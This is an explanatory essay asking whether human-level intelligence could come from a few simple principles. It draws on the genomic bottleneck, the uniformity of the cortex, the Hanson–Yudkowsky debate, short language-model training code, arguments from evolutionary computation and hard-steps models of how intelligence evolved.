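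"Few principles" here means that the learning method has a short description. It puts no limit on how much a system ends up knowing. A trained language model may consist of hundreds of gigabytes of numbers, but anyone with its training program, its data and the random numbers it started from could repeat the training and get the same model, provided the computers did the arithmetic in the same order. So

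shortest description of the trained system ≤ training program + data + random starting numbers

The dispute is about the length of the training program. In people, the inherited design corresponds to the program, and a lifetime of experience to the data.

### One circuit across the cortex

The best evidence for a short description comes from the cerebral cortex. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued that the cortex has much the same structure everywhere, whether an area handles sight, touch or language. He proposed that every area performs the same basic operation on different input. Steven Byrnes holds a modern version of this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he describes the human cortex as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of characteristic cell types and connections. The cortex has 16.3 billion neurons, which makes about 160 per unit. Byrnes thinks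 the whole cortex is more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random.

An experiment with ferrets supports the idea that sensory input shapes much of the cortex's organization. Michael Nielsen's *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his 2015 book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, describes how Mriganka Sur's team rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. In an ordinary visual cortex, small groups of neurons that each respond to edges at a particular angle form an orderly map. A similar map began to form in the rewired auditory cortex, and in simple tests with flashing lights the animals behaved as though they could see a little.

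Nielsen calls the result astonishing but points out that the tests measured only very crude vision. The new map was also less orderly than a normal one. If the cortex were uniform and the input determined everything, the two maps should have been equally orderly, unless the surgery delivered a poorer signal. Because seeing and hearing are ancient senses, the experiment reveals little about reasoning. Reading is better evidence because it is too recent for evolution to have built a mechanism for it. In people who learn to read, a patch of visual cortex comes to specialise in written words.

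### What fits into 775 megabytes

The genome limits how much design a baby can inherit. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs, or letters, and recording which of the four possible letters stands at each position takes two bits:

3.1 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes

A human brain has something like 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording where a single synapse leads means picking one neuron out of roughly 100 billion, which takes about 37 bits:

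10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 terabytes

That list is about 600,000 times too long for the genome, even without the strength of each connection. So genes must instead encode rules for growing the wiring and for changing it with experience. Such rules can be very short. An instruction to connect each cell of one type to its ten nearest neighbours of another type could account for billions of synapses, and a design for one cortical unit could be reused for all 100 million.

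But the limit still allows very complicated rules. At 40 bytes a line, 775 megabytes would hold about 19 million lines of program code. Only about a tenth of human DNA shows signs that natural selection has preserved its sequence, which would reduce the figure to about two million lines for the entire body, but a program of that length is still complicated. The comparison with code is loose, since DNA can set off processes that cells already carry out.

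Nielsen's own comparison makes the gap look wider. He allows ten numbers for every connection, which gives 70 quadrillion bits for a whole human brain, about half a billion times his figure of 125 million bits for genetic information. But that figure is his guess at the genetic difference between human and chimpanzee brains, so he is comparing a complete brain with only part of its design. Using the complete genome reduces the factor to about 11 million. Nielsen acknowledges that he has left out what people share with chimpanzees, but guesses that the most interesting principles lie in the difference.

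Even the 125 million bits are equivalent to 25 million words of English, about 30 times the length of the King James Bible. Nielsen thinks a group of specialists could understand that much between them, and he hopes that much of it is minor fine-tuning. He doubts that anyone will ever write a program of under a thousand lines that matches human thought, but he recommends working as though one existed, because optimists try more things. He ends with the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who said at a debate on AI in the 1980s that some of the promised advances might be a hundred Nobel prizes away. The genome could easily hold a hundred Nobel-winning ideas.

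The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who named this limit the genomic bottleneck, concludes instead that the genome must carry a lot of ready-made ability as well as a method of learning. He pointed out in a 2019 article that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders hatch ready to hunt. The bottleneck doesn't apply to very small brains. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing those connections would take around 60,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds 200 million bits.

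Zador and his colleagues later tested how far ability can be compressed. They trained a small network, standing in for the genome, to generate the connection strengths of a much larger one. On some image-recognition tasks, the larger network performed almost as well before seeing any examples as a fully trained network, although the description used to generate it was at least hundreds of times shorter than a full list of its connection strengths. A short inherited description can therefore contain finished skills. The genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, but its size doesn't show whether evolution used the space for one general learning method or for many innate abilities.

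### The case for many mechanisms

Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth summer project, argued in *The Society of Mind* that a mind is made up of many simple processes that work in very different ways, and that its power comes from "vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle." He later pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions and nuclei with significantly different structures, and that many of them have been shown to do different jobs. Some evolutionary psychologists take human universals, including music, dance, pronouns and swear words, as evidence that many specialised behaviours are built in.

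Nielsen finds this argument interesting but not compelling, because differences between regions could arise from shared principles, as the different motions of planets and comets arise from gravity. This is a good reply for the cortex, since a single learning method would produce specialised areas if each one received different input. The reply is weaker for the rest of the brain. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides can no longer form lasting memories of events, and the cortex doesn't learn to do the job instead, so at least some of the differences between regions are in their mechanisms.

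Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean also questioned whether the cortex is uniform. In *Science* in 2014, they argued that decades of looking for one standard cortical circuit had not produced agreement on what it computes. They suggested that the cortex has a set of reusable building blocks, for jobs such as holding an item in memory or routing a signal, and that each area combines them differently. Such a set might contain dozens of parts, which would make it more complicated than a single algorithm but far simpler than a separate design for each ability.

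Recent catalogues of brain cells partly support both sides. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues measured which genes were active in more than three million cells from about a hundred places in the adult human brain. They sorted the cells into 461 clusters and 3,313 finer groups, and found that neurons were highly diverse in the midbrain and hindbrain, the old parts at the base of the brain. Also in 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared eight areas of the human cortex and found the same 24 broad kinds of cell in all of them, although the proportions varied and the main visual area had some specialised cells of its own.

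A cell type isn't a mental mechanism, and many of the differences between cell types may have nothing to do with thinking. But the catalogues fit a mixed picture, in which a fairly uniform cortex sits on top of much more varied older structures. If that is right, the number of principles engineers need depends on how much of what the older structures do is required in a thinking machine. Such a machine presumably doesn't need breathing or hunger, but it might be hard to build one without curiosity and attention.

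### Byrnes's undiscovered core

Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His main evidence is the human brain, whose design fits into a small genome. He also briefly makes the recency argument, that this design hardly changed after the split from chimpanzees but was enough to invent computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have published dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. He argues that a correct and complete theory could be turned into a program that does what the cortex does, and that no existing theory has led to more than toy models. He concludes that there must be a powerful learning algorithm that nobody has found.

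Byrnes also argues from how people take up new work. A person piloting an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves within hours, without a research programme or a new kind of brain. He expects an AGI to be equally general, so no human or machine would have to adapt it to each job. He gave an example of something language models can't do, which was to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He predicted that they never would, however much developers trained them or added tools around them.

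Byrnes answers four objections. The first is that somebody would surely have found such a powerful algorithm if it existed. He concedes that valuable ideas seldom go unnoticed for long, but names some that did, such as wheels on suitcases and Judea Pearl's framework for cause and effect. He adds that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, despite a million-dollar prize, and that its proof might still turn out to be elegant. The second objection is that language models will reach superintelligence first. He says only that he disagrees and that everyone will find out quite soon. The third is that a new algorithm would just be another kind of machine learning. He replies that kinds of machine learning can differ enormously, and he expects this one to need far less computing power. The fourth is that language models will discover the new method themselves. He doubts this, and puts them in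 the same category as search engines and programming libraries, which help researchers without replacing them.

The human brain proves that a learning method of this power exists, but not that the method is simpler than the genome requires or that language models lack it. One reader of the essay commented that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, and that the brain looks far more complicated. Another, who had built models of the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help select actions), suggested under *Foom & Doom 1* that a language model may already do roughly what the cortex does. In that case, the model would lack the older parts of the brain, and AGI would be a language model with additions.

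The second reader's proposal fits the cell catalogues rather well, and it would reverse what a uniform cortex implies for building AI. Byrnes treats the cortex as the part that AI has yet to match. If engineers have already built an equivalent, the remaining work is in the varied machinery beneath the cortex, which is the part least likely to have a short description.

Many well-funded researchers agree with Byrnes that something is missing, but they disagree about what it is. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, they are convinced that evolution gave human minds a basic ingredient that training on text can't reproduce. Some blame the structure of language models and others blame how the models learn, and several have left leading AI companies to build alternatives. If the missing ingredient were simple and could be identified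 by studying the human brain, one might expect them to agree more.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changed

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language in which computers can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

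Byrnes's logical point stands, since the proof was there to be found for 167 years. It is much less clear that the proof is elegant. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic cut it within five days to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). An incomplete written account of the ideas already takes 265 pages. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that the argument contains far more mathematics than he had imagined necessary, and that he expects others to simplify it massively. The episode suggests that the first description that works can be a poor measure of complexity. There was likewise no reason for evolution to make DNA concise, so the principles behind the brain may be much shorter than the DNA that encodes them.

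The way Alpöge found the proof is more awkward for Byrnes. Alpöge says he chose the direction, which was to combine two very different ideas he had seen work in a simpler setting. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end and supplied dozens of steps that amazed him. A search engine doesn't do that, so the objection that language models might discover the next method themselves looks stronger than it did in 2025, although a human expert still pointed Claude towards the right problem.

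A few months before the proof, Byrnes (2026) restated his position in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, arguing that language models get most of their ability from imitating human text. He thinks much less comes from a later stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at problems with checkable answers. He estimates that if this stage used half the computing power, it might supply only 0.01% of the information the model takes in. He also cites a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that a model without this stage could generally solve the same problems as the version with it, given a thousand or so attempts. He warns that the study used older and weaker models.

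He concluded that language models do best where they have both human concepts to copy and checkable answers, so on his account they should do well in mathematics. He still held that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever." But he found it hard to say which real achievements this would rule out. He was confident that language models couldn't invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but nobody can test that soon.

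The proof does test another claim from the same discussion. Byrnes compared learning from a machine's mathematical result to hearing a stranger's name, because mathematicians can quickly fit the result into ideas they already have. He was thinking mainly of the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that an OpenAI model had settled in May. The comparison also suits a later result on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says the proof of that result mostly combined ideas that people had toyed with. The proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance, and mathematicians expect to spend months on it. Untidy code explains some of that delay, but Byrnes's comparison still describes this proof poorly.

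A reader objected more fundamentally to Byrnes's estimate of 0.01%, arguing that some information matters far more than the rest. A script for reinforcement learning takes about 500 lines, the reader noted, while a model's knowledge of towns and pastries takes up far more space. The objection is especially strong against Byrnes because the core he is looking for is supposed to be short. A short method contains little information, so a training stage could have added one even if it supplied only a small share of the total.

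Byrnes has another argument that doesn't depend on counting information. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026), he argues that a model can't learn to keep learning just by copying the output of people who do. Developers might build a system that collects new data and retrains itself, but the continual learning would then come from the program that runs the training loop. That seems right, and it makes the missing piece sound rather small. Whether such a loop would be enough is an engineering question that nobody can answer by studying the brain alone.

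In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander asks how far a new method would have to be from current language models. He lists six landmarks in their development, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the step-by-step reasoning of 2024, and arranges them like an evolutionary tree. A successor might branch off near the top and keep almost everything, or it might start again from the root. Byrnes's brain-like AI would branch off quite low, whereas a language model with a training loop would add only a small branch at the top.

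### Hanson and Yudkowsky on architecture and content

From 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a small team could suddenly build an AI far ahead of everyone else's. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson said the answer depended on how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. Yudkowsky expected perhaps about ten such insights and thought a machine with the right architecture could skip most of what people had learned. Hanson expected general insights to add little compared with a vast stock of learned content.

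One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a general factor that architecture might improve. Hanson replied that this pattern could come from brain chemistry or from clever people tending to marry each other, and that there was little reason to think very clever people have a different architecture. Yudkowsky also pointed to the invention of science, which brought progress in many fields at once. Hanson answered that science needed enough people in contact with one another but no change in the brain.

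To support his view, Hanson cited research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He added that older AI researchers saw most new architectures as rearrangements of old ones, and that most successes came when cheaper hardware let people run old methods with more computation. He was also impressed by Douglas Lenat, who concluded from his celebrated program Eurisko that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. Lenat's next project, Cyc, employed people to enter facts about the world by hand.

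Yudkowsky was right that Cyc only appeared to understand its facts. He said that replacing its English words with random symbols would show how little it understood. Modern systems use nothing from its database. But Hanson was right that content matters a great deal. Language models depend on enormous amounts of human writing, and developers put great effort into choosing the right mixture. Hanson also expected AI architectures to converge on a standard design, so that improvements would spread easily, while Yudkowsky expected them to stay too different for that. Nearly every leading system now uses the Transformer.

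The number of insights is harder to judge. Alexander's six landmarks would support Yudkowsky's view. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 in 2023 as the product of hundreds of small improvements, which would support Hanson's. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a design can rest on a few ideas and still need many adjustments before it works well.

Yudkowsky has claimed two later successes. When AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without any human games and surpassed every earlier player, he said human knowledge of Go had turned out to be dispensable. Hanson thought this was weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could manage without much content. DeepMind's system for StarCraft II, a more complicated game, did start from human games. Yudkowsky also said in 2021 that people can design cars without having an area of cortex for it, and that GPT-3 had done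 more with a simpler architecture than even he had expected. In the original debate he had argued that human-level AI would work across many fields, but he had not clearly predicted that its design would be simple.

Each of them was therefore partly right. A general method made it possible to absorb the content in bulk. Hanson had underestimated how much one general method could do and expected people to build up the content piece by piece, while Yudkowsky had thought a general method would make the content unnecessary.

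### Short programs trained on a great deal of text

The core code of a language model is short. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program called nanoGPT that trains a small one with about 300 lines of code for the model and 300 for the training loop. It relies on a large software library to do the calculus and run the chips, and the leading companies need much more code to spread the work over thousands of machines. The essential program would take up some tens of kilobytes. By comparison, the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 810 gigabytes, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

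This is strong evidence against the idea that builders must put in a separate mechanism for each ability. Nobody wrote a part of nanoGPT for grammar or for arithmetic. Researchers have found specialised parts inside trained models, such as components that detect a repeated sequence and predict how it will continue, but training produced them. A finished mind could therefore be as diverse as Minsky believed and still come from a short method.

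It is weaker evidence that the short method contains everything important, because the training text includes a vast number of worked examples of human reasoning. If mechanisms can be learned, as Heyes argues, the model may have learned some principles of human thought from those examples. Counting lines of code would miss these principles, and a developer who wanted to go beyond what people have written might have to supply them in some other way.

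Children learn from far less language than AI models do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13 or so, about a hundred-thousandth of the amount used to train Llama 3.1. Byrnes and Sutskever believe a better learning method explains the difference, but Zador's work suggests that a large amount of inherited structure would explain it too. Sight and touch also give children information that text doesn't.

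Byrnes gives the example of deaf children in Nicaragua who had not grown up with a grammatical language and created one among themselves, Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained on no grammatical text would not create one. This shows that people have something imitation can't provide. But it can't show that the missing thing is one general method, because linguists who believe in an inborn mechanism for language use the same case as evidence for their view.

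AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, is still the clearest demonstration that a short method can work without human data. It learned chess and Go from only the rules. But those games have fixed rules and a definite winner. Until a similarly short program learns language or science without human examples, nobody can tell how much of a language model's intelligence comes from its few principles and how much from the people who wrote its training text.

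## Whether a short design is easy to find

A design can be short and still be very hard to find. A 1,000-bit program is about as long as one sentence of English, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰¹, programs of that length. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. If each had tried one design at random, together they could have expected to find a particular string of about 100 to 133 bits. Evolution can't have found a much longer design by blind trial unless a huge number of different designs would have worked.

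A long search becomes feasible when partial success earns partial reward. Imagine a panel of 1,000 switches with one correct setting. If a lamp lights up only when every switch is right, someone who doesn't know the setting faces all 10³⁰¹ combinations. If a meter counts the correct switches instead, they can flip each switch once, keep the changes that raise the count, and finish within 1,000 flips. Now suppose the switches come in 50 groups of 20, and each group has its own lamp. The search takes at most 50 × 2²⁰ tries, or about 52 million. In general,

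cost of search ≈ number of groups × 2^(switches per group) × cost of one test

The total number of switches matters far less than how many have to be right at the same time.

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with protein folding. A chain of 300 amino acids could fold into more than 10²⁸⁵ shapes, and trying them at random would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Most proteins nevertheless fold within seconds, because the chain loses energy as it approaches the right shape, which guides it there. But evolution selected those chains for folding reliably, and a new problem may not offer similar guidance.

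The last premise of the recency argument is that engineers can find the few human mechanisms still missing. That depends on which kind of panel they face. Even a single missing mechanism could be one large group of switches.

### Two arguments from evolution

Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that, since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably do the same before long. Moravec compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before people did. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of this reasoning. Their argument from problem difficulty has four premises:

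1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not especially hard for evolution.
3. If it is not especially hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that repeatedly makes random changes to candidate designs and keeps the better designs. The argument from evolutionary algorithms shares premises 1 and 2, but replaces premises 3 and 4 with the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to carry out as much selection as evolution needed, within a human timescale. The conclusion is that running evolutionary algorithms on these computers should produce human-level intelligence.

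In the first version, researchers have to be clever enough to find the design. In the second, a large enough computer finds it for them and they don't have to understand it, so the limit would be hardware rather than software.

Premise 3 is plausible but uncertain. Shulman, in the talk slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, treats evolution's success as an upper bound on how difficult a problem is for people, who can plan and use theory. People have managed supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are hard to reach by small random changes. But decades of attempts to build a living cell from simple chemicals suggest that people can't quickly match everything evolution has done. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that the case for premise 3 has to come from outside biology. Anyone optimistic enough about engineers wouldn't need the evolutionary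 argument.

### The cost of repeating evolution

To estimate how large a computer the second argument requires, Shulman and Bostrom count neurons. They ignore the first three billion years of life, on the grounds that engineers can plug a computer into the mains and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive at a time, and giving each of them the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10²⁴. Another factor of ten for all other animals makes 10²⁵. (Before farming, all the humans on Earth had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.)

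Running a billion years of this in one year means running it a billion times faster than it happened, so

computing speed needed = 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × FLOP/s per neuron = 10³⁴ × FLOP/s per neuron

The last factor depends on how much detail the simulation includes:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
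| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Realistic neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The top follows from their inputs, but the bottom appears to be a slip, since their stated inputs give 10³⁴. At 10³¹, each neuron would perform one operation every 17 minutes.

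The corrected figures also fit their conclusion better. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. They wrote that even a century of such progress would not close the gap. With the printed figure of 10³¹, a century would have been just about enough. With 10³⁴ it would take 120 years, and with 10⁴⁴ nearly 190.

Another estimate agrees with the corrected figure. According to *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), Cotra, whose widely read report forecasts AI from biological comparisons, estimated that all nervous systems since the first neurons have performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. A computer running at 10³⁴ FLOP/s for a year would perform 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP.

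Engineers could surely produce intelligence with less computation than evolution used. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of its selection acted on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. It also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. The extra food and slower growth that a bigger brain required often outweighed its benefits to an animal. Engineers could select for intelligence alone and set increasingly difficult tests. But Shulman and Bostrom could find no good basis for estimating how much computation this would save, and wrote that the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten.

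That range is too wide to support any forecast. After a reduction of 5 or 10 powers of ten, the least demanding version would still take at least 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, tens of thousands of times more than a training run of 10²⁷. A reduction of 25 would bring it down to 3 × 10¹⁶, which a good gaming PC could finish in under an hour. Nobody has evolved a human-level mind with so little computation, so the largest reductions are clearly not easy to achieve, but most of the range is still possible.

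The estimate also omits the animals' environment. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* objects that simulating every neuron in history would not be enough to simulate evolution. An animal's brain is useful only in an environment, and a simulation would have to supply the physically realistic one that evolution already had. Shulman and Bostrom had considered this, and they accept that simulating the environment down to its microscopic physics would be hopeless and that robots living in the real world might need millions of years. But they think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. The success of AI in mathematics supports them for at least one kind of reasoning, since it did not require simulating a natural environment.

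### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Both arguments need premise 2, which looks like the safest one. But intelligence could still have been very hard to evolve, even though it evolved on the only planet we have been able to study closely. Every civilisation would find that evolution produced its ancestors, whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

This problem doesn't arise for abilities that observers could do without. Bats and dolphins find their way by echolocation, but people could have evolved on a planet where no animal did. If echolocation evolves either on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them, seeing it here multiplies the odds in favor of the second hypothesis by 100.

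Its force depends on how one should reason from the fact that one exists, which is disputed. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Suppose you know this and see that the number on your door is ten or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers, here everyone God created. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. With heads you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, and with tails the chance was only 1%. So

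probability of heads = 1 / (1 + 0.01) = 100/101

The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so tails is a hundred times as likely before you learn your room number. Learning the number then shifts the odds towards heads by the same factor, so they end up even.

The two rules give very different results when applied to evolution. The first, with evolved civilisations as the group, implies that our existence provides no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The second implies that our existence favours easy evolution by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom say that someone who accepts the second rule should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, even if all the biological evidence favoured the opposite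 conclusion by a trillion trillion to one.

We should be suspicious when the Self-Indication Assumption gives conclusions that hardly depend on the evidence. It also implies that anyone who gives the slightest credence to an infinite universe full of observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who argue that intelligent life is very rare, admit that the assumption could greatly undermine their result. They list some of its strange consequences but leave open whether it is right, and philosophers haven't settled the matter. It seems wiser to rest premise 2 on biological evidence that doesn't require the assumption.

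### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Our existence guarantees that everything necessary for human intelligence evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of it evolved twice. If similar abilities evolved separately in other animals, luck is a poor explanation for them.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Yet octopuses use tools, remember what they learn and can unscrew jar lids. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated from our line about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that judges them comparable to the non-human great apes, although other researchers rank them below chimpanzees.

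For a long time it was unclear whether birds and mammals had evolved intelligence separately. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes two rival accounts. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found circuits in bird brains that resembled those of the mammalian neocortex, and he concluded that both groups had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the bird circuits and the neocortex grow from different regions, which suggested separate origins.

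Three studies published in February 2025 mostly favour separate origins. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) recorded when and where neurons form in the embryos of chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits were very similar, but they developed at different times, in different orders and in different places. Bastienne Zaremba's team found that birds and mammals build similar circuits out of different types of cell. Niklas Kempynck and Nikolai Hecker found that chickens, mice and humans share some of the DNA that guides the development of these regions, so the origins aren't completely separate. Ikerbasque, a Basque research foundation, reports that most of the neurons that pass signals on evolved separately, while the neurons that dampen signals are old and shared.

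Birds also offer a partial test of how special the cortical design is. According to *Conscious birds*, researchers have found layers, columns and repeated circuits in bird brains, but only in the areas that process the senses. Crows therefore seem to plan and solve problems without a uniform six-layered sheet. That makes it more likely that evolution could approach intelligence by several routes rather than only through one particular arrangement.

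This evidence is limited because neurons evolved only once, as far as anyone knows, and the shared ancestor may have had some inconspicuous feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, have evolved many times, but all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. We also can't be sure that a crow's brain could be scaled up into something like ours. A system can perform well at some tasks without being a step towards general intelligence, as chess programs that beat people do.

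No other living animal has reached the human level of intelligence. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. Humans may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction, and if so, they removed the best example of a second species with similar abilities.

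The evidence from other animals helps the recency argument by suggesting that something similar to the ape-like base is not extremely hard to find, since evolution came close to it several times. But we can infer almost nothing from this evidence about the last step, from apes to humans.

### Why all hard steps look alike

The timing of evolution provides some evidence about that step. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans took a substantial part of the Earth's habitable lifetime to appear. He saw no reason why the time evolution normally takes should be close to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, it should have appeared here much earlier. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, and that Earth is one of the rare planets where it evolved in time. He suggested that the delay comes from one or two "hard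 steps", changes so improbable that each would usually take longer than the habitable period.

Robin Hanson illustrated such steps with an example about locks, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. A person must open five locks by trial and error, and the expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. With unlimited time, the actual times would reveal which lock was which. If each person instead has only one hour for all five, and we look only at those who succeed, the harder locks become difficult to tell apart. In one successful run the times were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, so the two easy locks still stand out, but the other three look equally difficult. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful runs, because any run in which it took longer would have failed.

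Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, adds that the time left over at the end follows a similar distribution, which allows a rough count of the hard steps. The chance of completing *n* of them by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), gives the average time of the last one as

average finishing time / habitable period = n / (n + 1)

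The Earth is 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so humans arrived about 80% of the way through that time. This is about what we would expect if there were four steps. Seven steps are possible but less likely, since only 21% (0.8⁷) of successful planets would have finished this early. A hundred steps are practically impossible.

The model also makes it unlikely that more than one hard step happened recently. Suppose the last one occurred in our own line since the split from chimpanzees, about six million years ago. The others should be scattered evenly over the preceding 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any particular one also fell within those six million years is 6 / 4,500, or 0.13%. If there were five steps in total, the chance that any of the other four did is about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that there has been at most one hard step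 since the split. Even if the relevant steps could happen only after vertebrates reached land, some 340 million years ago, the chance would be less than 2% for each additional step.

There may have been no hard steps. Mills and colleagues argue that human evolution may have had to wait for a suitable environment, especially enough oxygen in the air, and then proceeded fairly predictably. They also doubt that an event must have been improbable just because it seems to have happened only once. The first success may have crowded out later ones, or the others may have died out without trace. Biologists long treated the capture of a photosynthetic bacterium by a more complex cell as a unique event, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three species of *Paulinella* are known to have descended from that event, and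 we wouldn't know about it if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and the five most popular candidates for hard steps are spaced roughly evenly, as the model predicts.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend Carter with a statistical analysis. In their version with three transitions, they find a probability of about 99% that a planet like ours would have less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence in time. But this result depends heavily on their starting assumption that a transition could take up to 10¹⁹ years on average, with every power of ten below that equally likely. The dates fit a wait of a trillion years just as well as one of a trillion trillion. The analysis therefore shows only that the fossil record can't rule out extreme luck.

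Evidence about the origin of life matters less here, because AI engineers don't need to create life. This evidence includes *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025), which calculates odds of 13 to 1 that life starts quickly on planets like ours.

### Whether one lucky step would defeat the recency argument

The model implies at most one hard step, but it doesn't limit how hard that step was. In principle, a single recent step could be a group of 200 switches that all had to be right at once. The human addition would then be recent and short, as the recency argument claims, but engineers might still never find it by searching.

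*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how this could have happened. It proposes that human intelligence combines an "easy" module, which ordinary selection can improve, with a "hard" module, which evolution found by sheer luck. On this account, our ape-like ancestors had an early version of the easy module and a crude substitute for the hard one. When the hard module appeared, selection quickly adapted the easy module to it, producing humans. The speed of these later changes would then be evidence only of how easy it was to improve the easy module.

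The post measures the difficulty of a design by finding the program that produces it with the lowest value of

length of the program + log₂(its running time)

The time needed for a systematic search through all programs grows roughly as 2 to the power of this number, so even a value of 200 would make the search hopeless. The post conjectures that the value for an AGI is large. It concludes that engineers will have to copy the hard module from the human brain and can improve only the easy one.

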